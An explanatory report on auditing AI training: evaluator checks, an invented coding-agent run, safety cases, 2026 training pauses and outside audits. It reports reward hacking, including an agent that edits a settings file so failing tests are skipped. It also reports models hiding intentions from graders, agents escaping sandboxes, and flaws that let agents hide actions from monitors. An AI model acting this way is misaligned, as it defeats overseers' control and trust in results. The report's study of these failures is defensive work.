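Yang and colleagues divide this work into three measurements. Policy capability is how well the model does on tests kept out of training. Feedback fidelity is how closely the reward still matches what its designers wanted. Experience quality is whether the tasks and environments are valid, varied and useful to learn from. The table gives the minimum evidence they ask for at each level of the supervision ladder.

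| Level | Policy capability | Feedback fidelity | Experience quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: human answer or judgment for each instance | Results on held-out problems under a fixed procedure | Quality, agreement and coverage of the human labels | Separate training and test problems |
| L1: human criteria in a reusable evaluator | Results in the trained field and beyond it, under an outside evaluator | Accuracy, calibration, robustness and bias of the evaluator on separate data | Coverage of the supplied tasks, and any shift in them |
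| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | Held-out results, with checks on consistency or reasoning where relevant | An audit suited to the reward source | Generalisation across the supplied tasks and environments |
| L3: generated tasks and environments | Results on frozen tests unconnected to the generated tasks | Agreement with an independent verifier, a program that runs the work, or a small human audit | Variety, difficulty, novelty, validity and solvability of tasks, and transfer to outside ones |
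| L4: rewards, tasks and policy adapt together | Frozen external results throughout the run | Drift between the training reward and independent evaluation | Stability and variety over time, with trials that freeze one component |

The feedback audit has to suit the type of reward. For a reward model, a developer can use RM-Bench, which rewrites the same content in different styles. If the score changes with the style, the reward model is responding to something other than content. For a language-model judge, JudgeBench provides pairs of right and wrong answers from fields where people can check which is right. For a reward based on the policy's certainty, the developer has to compare certainty with correctness. Yang and colleagues warn against using the same family of judges for training and for the final evaluation, because a bias they share would raise both scores.

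An evaluator that tests well before training can still fail during training, because the policy can learn to produce errors that the evaluator accepts, as happened in Zhou's experiment. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to test evaluators on the outputs of a policy that has trained against them. They describe how to certify that an evaluator will stay reliable under this pressure as an open problem.

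Capability tests also need some care, because an agent can succeed often without being dependable. The pass@k measure described earlier gives credit if any one of k attempts is right. A stricter measure requires all k to be right. If an agent makes G attempts at a task and c are right, the chance that k of them drawn at random are all right is

C(c, k) ÷ C(G, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six right attempts out of eight and k = 2, this chance is 54 percent, while pass@2 is 96 percent. A company that plans to let the agent work unattended should care more about the lower figure.

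Yang and colleagues find that researchers measure capability much better than they measure feedback or experience. Public leaderboards rarely show whether a judge used in training agrees with an independent one. Each research group also has its own measures of how varied generated tasks are and how faithful environments are.

### An audit of an imagined coding agent

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks that a language model generates. The generator takes an open-source project, inserts a fault, describes the problem and writes hidden tests. The agent tries to repair the project and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass. Each training step uses 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasts 2,000 steps, so the agent makes about a million attempts at 64,000 tasks.

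Before the run, engineers write a frozen external test of 500 tasks in private projects that the generator never receives. 400 are repairs, 50 are requests for new features, and 50 cannot be completed as written, so the agent should report the problem. A separate team writes the tests for these tasks. Nobody changes the tasks, tools or time limits during the run. When the agent succeeds about half the time, the 400 repair tasks give a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a one-point change could easily be due to chance.

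The company also sets aside a fixed batch of generated tasks that it never trains on. It computes an internal score by running the agent's work on this batch through the same hidden tests that supply the training reward. The ordinary training reward would be a poor substitute for this score. If the generator aims for tasks that the agent solves half the time, the average reward will stay near one half however much the agent improves or cheats.

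Every 500 steps, engineers who do not work on the run check the scorer independently by examining 200 solutions from the fixed batch that passed the tests. They read the agent's changes, run their own tests and record how many solutions are wrong. Other engineers read 100 newly generated tasks to check that the description and the tests agree, that the task can be done with the tools provided, and that an agent could not pass the tests without doing the work.

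A program can collect statistics on all the tasks, such as how often the agent solves them, how many are near-copies, and how many come from each source project. If most new tasks come from a few projects, the generator is probably reusing material.

The table gives invented results for such a run.

| Step | Internal score | Passing solutions that were wrong | Internal score without wrong solutions | External repair tasks solved | Faulty tasks among 100 read |
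|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3% | 39% | 42% | 4 |
| 500 | 52% | 4% | 50% | 49% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 6% | 57% | 53% | 5 |
| 1,500 | 70% | 13% | 61% | 53% | 6 |
| 2,000 | 78% | 24% | 59% | 51% | 5 |

Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the internal score rises by 17 points, but the agent gains only two points once wrong solutions are removed and makes no progress on the external tasks. The company should stop the run when the internal reward rises but external results stall. It should write the rule down beforehand, for example that training pauses if the internal score rises at two checkpoints in a row while the external score does not. Here, the growing share of wrong solutions would justify an investigation at step 1,500, before the rule took effect.

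Yang and colleagues caution that such a divergence does not show what caused it. Here the engineers can find the cause by reading the wrong solutions, most of which change a settings file so that the test program skips any test that fails. The people reading new tasks missed this because the tasks were sound and the fault was in the environment. The company can make the file read-only, return to the policy saved at step 1,000 and continue training from there.

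If the share of wrong solutions had stayed low, the tasks would be a more likely cause. The company could then restart two copies from step 1,000, training one on tasks from the still-adapting generator and the other on a fixed set of outside tasks. If only the second copy improved on the external test, the generated tasks had probably become too narrow.

The external test also becomes less useful as the company reuses it. If the company keeps adjusting the run until the external score rises, it is using that score to train the model, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they had Claude Sonnet 5 raise another model's Petri score. The company would then need to test the model on new tasks that it hadn't used to guide those adjustments.

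### Safety cases for training

After an audit, somebody has to decide whether the results justify continuing. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases for such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, which it defines to include designing, training and fine-tuning a model.

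OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines call full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

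Several of OpenAI's guidelines concern rewards and tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company wants both agents and people to review training data. It also wants developers to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit an environment, and to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which the run cannot continue. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that agents should find and repair environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating.

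Another guideline deals with faults that spread from one model to the next. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the technology site IT之家, reports that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, including its use to generate data or score other models. For instance, if the model that wrote tests for the imagined coding agent turned out to be unreliable, the company would need to know which of the 64,000 tasks it had written.

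Bu also describes how the decision is made. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

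This arrangement gives several people the power to stop training, but all of them work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines partly address this by opening the documents to oversight bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and by giving auditors enough access to check the claims. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the proposals would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

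OpenAI already had evidence that reward sources need this kind of review. In some training runs for recent models, automated graders could read the reasoning of the models they scored, which was against company policy. The experiments on penalising suspicious reasoning showed that this can teach a model to keep its intentions out of what it writes. OpenAI discovered the error because it built an automated detection system, and it found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis and adds that Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning of three models in 8 percent of their training episodes.

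To find this error, someone had to check what information each grader received. Reading the graders' scores or checking whether the answers were right would not have exposed it. A safety case would cover this fault if it listed those inputs, with evidence from the running system, but not if it only stated the policy.

The September guidelines' rule for stopping a run would not have shortened the delay in the September incident. Under that rule, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, but in the incident a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run still continued. A rule OpenAI had announced in August fits the case better, because under it staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

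### What developers paused, reviewed and resumed

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show what a developer examines when it stops training. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes these steps and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

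Most of the review concerned containment. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, separated risky workloads from the internet, and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the monitored computation.

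These measures help stop an agent from leaving its environment, but they do much less to show whether its task is possible or whether the grader accepts copied work, which were the faults OpenAI's researchers had found in training. OpenAI also reported improving its reward models and training models not to exploit graders, but it gave no figures for how many tasks or graders it had reviewed.

Similarly, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

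OpenAI paused training again after an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences during the pause and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, without live internet access.

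In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

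By November, OpenAI had made some of these precautions part of its normal process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them.

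OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions. Mowshowitz, quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, notes that the company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Tests of a finished model can justify stopping a release, but before the next run someone still has to work out which rewards or tasks produced the behaviour. OpenAI's September guidelines call for experiments to do this, such as removing one part of the training and comparing the results.

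### What laws and voluntary pledges cover

Legal duties mostly apply to models rather than to the rewards and tasks used to train them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering rewards and tasks. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. This could include a description of the reward source. But a company could accurately describe a verifier without measuring how often it accepts wrong answers, or describe a task generator without anyone reading a sample of the tasks.

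Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Act's voluntary code of practice adds evaluations at chosen points during development, so this oversight can begin before a model is finished, but these evaluations still test only the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used only inside the company circumvents oversight. A faulty reward could become relevant under the law if it produced a model that did this, but the law sets no standard for rewards.

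In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. On that reading, these processes would not cover a faulty grader in an early training run until OpenAI used the resulting model. OpenAI's September guidelines cover more of the training process than this account of its legal duties does.

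The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself and have outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help write best practice that could later become technical standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

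Voluntary pledges have so far given outsiders a closer view of training than these laws have. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee but can't be enforced in court.

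OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and two of the assessments extend to training.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample saved versions of the model and see the model's attempts at training tasks. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months with relevant training data and records of how the company intervened in training. To test the claim about incentives properly, Apollo will have to examine which behaviour training rewarded as well as how the finished model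 behaves.

Of the other two, Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its runs. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

### Objections to auditing

**Audits sample too little.** Suppose one in 1,000 passing solutions in the imagined run contains a dangerous fault. A sample of 200 has an 18 percent chance of including one, and all five samples together have a 63 percent chance. Engineers would have to read about 3,000 solutions to be 95 percent sure of seeing one. If the fault appears only in unusual circumstances that never arise during the audit, reading more would not help.

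Random audits are better at finding common faults than rare ones, and common faults have the most influence on what a policy learns. A fault that affects 5 percent of passing solutions would almost certainly appear in the first 200 audited. For rare and serious behaviour, a developer can also monitor every attempt automatically and have people read the flagged cases. The random sample is still necessary because it can reveal types of fault that the monitor wasn't designed to detect.

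The November agreements give some support to the objection that outside auditors lack access. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff, so they have much less access than an employee. METR's assessment is narrower than the survey it had proposed. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three former OpenAI safety researchers argue that these terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

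An auditor can answer some questions without an employee's access. To estimate how often a grader accepts wrong work, for example, it needs a sample it chose itself, the grader's exact inputs and enough computing power to repeat the scoring. Apollo may also publish which questions it could not assess, and state when OpenAI has refused to confirm a finding. This protects readers from mistaking a narrow audit for a complete one. It doesn't help if the company leaves a run that had problems out of the agreed scope, because an auditor that cannot see a list of all runs could not notice the omission.

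**Oversight brings back labour that automation saved.** If each passing solution in the imagined run takes 15 minutes to check and each generated task takes half an hour, the five audits take 500 hours. Checking all million attempts at the same speed would take about 256,000 hours. Writing the 500 external tasks would be the largest part of the oversight work, taking around 4,000 hours if each takes a day, though the company could reuse them in later runs until they were no longer useful.

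Audits take far less work than human scoring because the work grows with the number of checkpoints and samples, not the number of attempts. The saving is smaller for complicated environments. A reviewer may need a day or more if judging one task requires understanding a generated online shop of 2,000 lines. Monitoring also has a computing cost, which OpenAI estimates at 20 percent, a substantial amount for a company that spends billions on computing. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security requirements had also caused great cost and delay.

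**Auditing models may share the trained model's errors.** Developers will use models for much of the checking, as OpenAI already does. If two auditing models each miss 10 percent of faults, both will miss 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent if they make the same mistakes. In the second case, the second model catches no additional faults but appears to confirm the first model's results. Zhou's judges shared many errors despite coming from different model families.

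Yang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of evidence, such as running the work, using frozen evaluators from another model family and having experts check occasional samples. They also recommend keeping this evidence out of the reward so that the policy cannot learn to satisfy it. A developer can plant faulty tasks and wrong solutions among the real ones and count how many the auditing models miss. Planted faults only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of, so people should still read randomly chosen tasks and solutions even if the miss rate is low.
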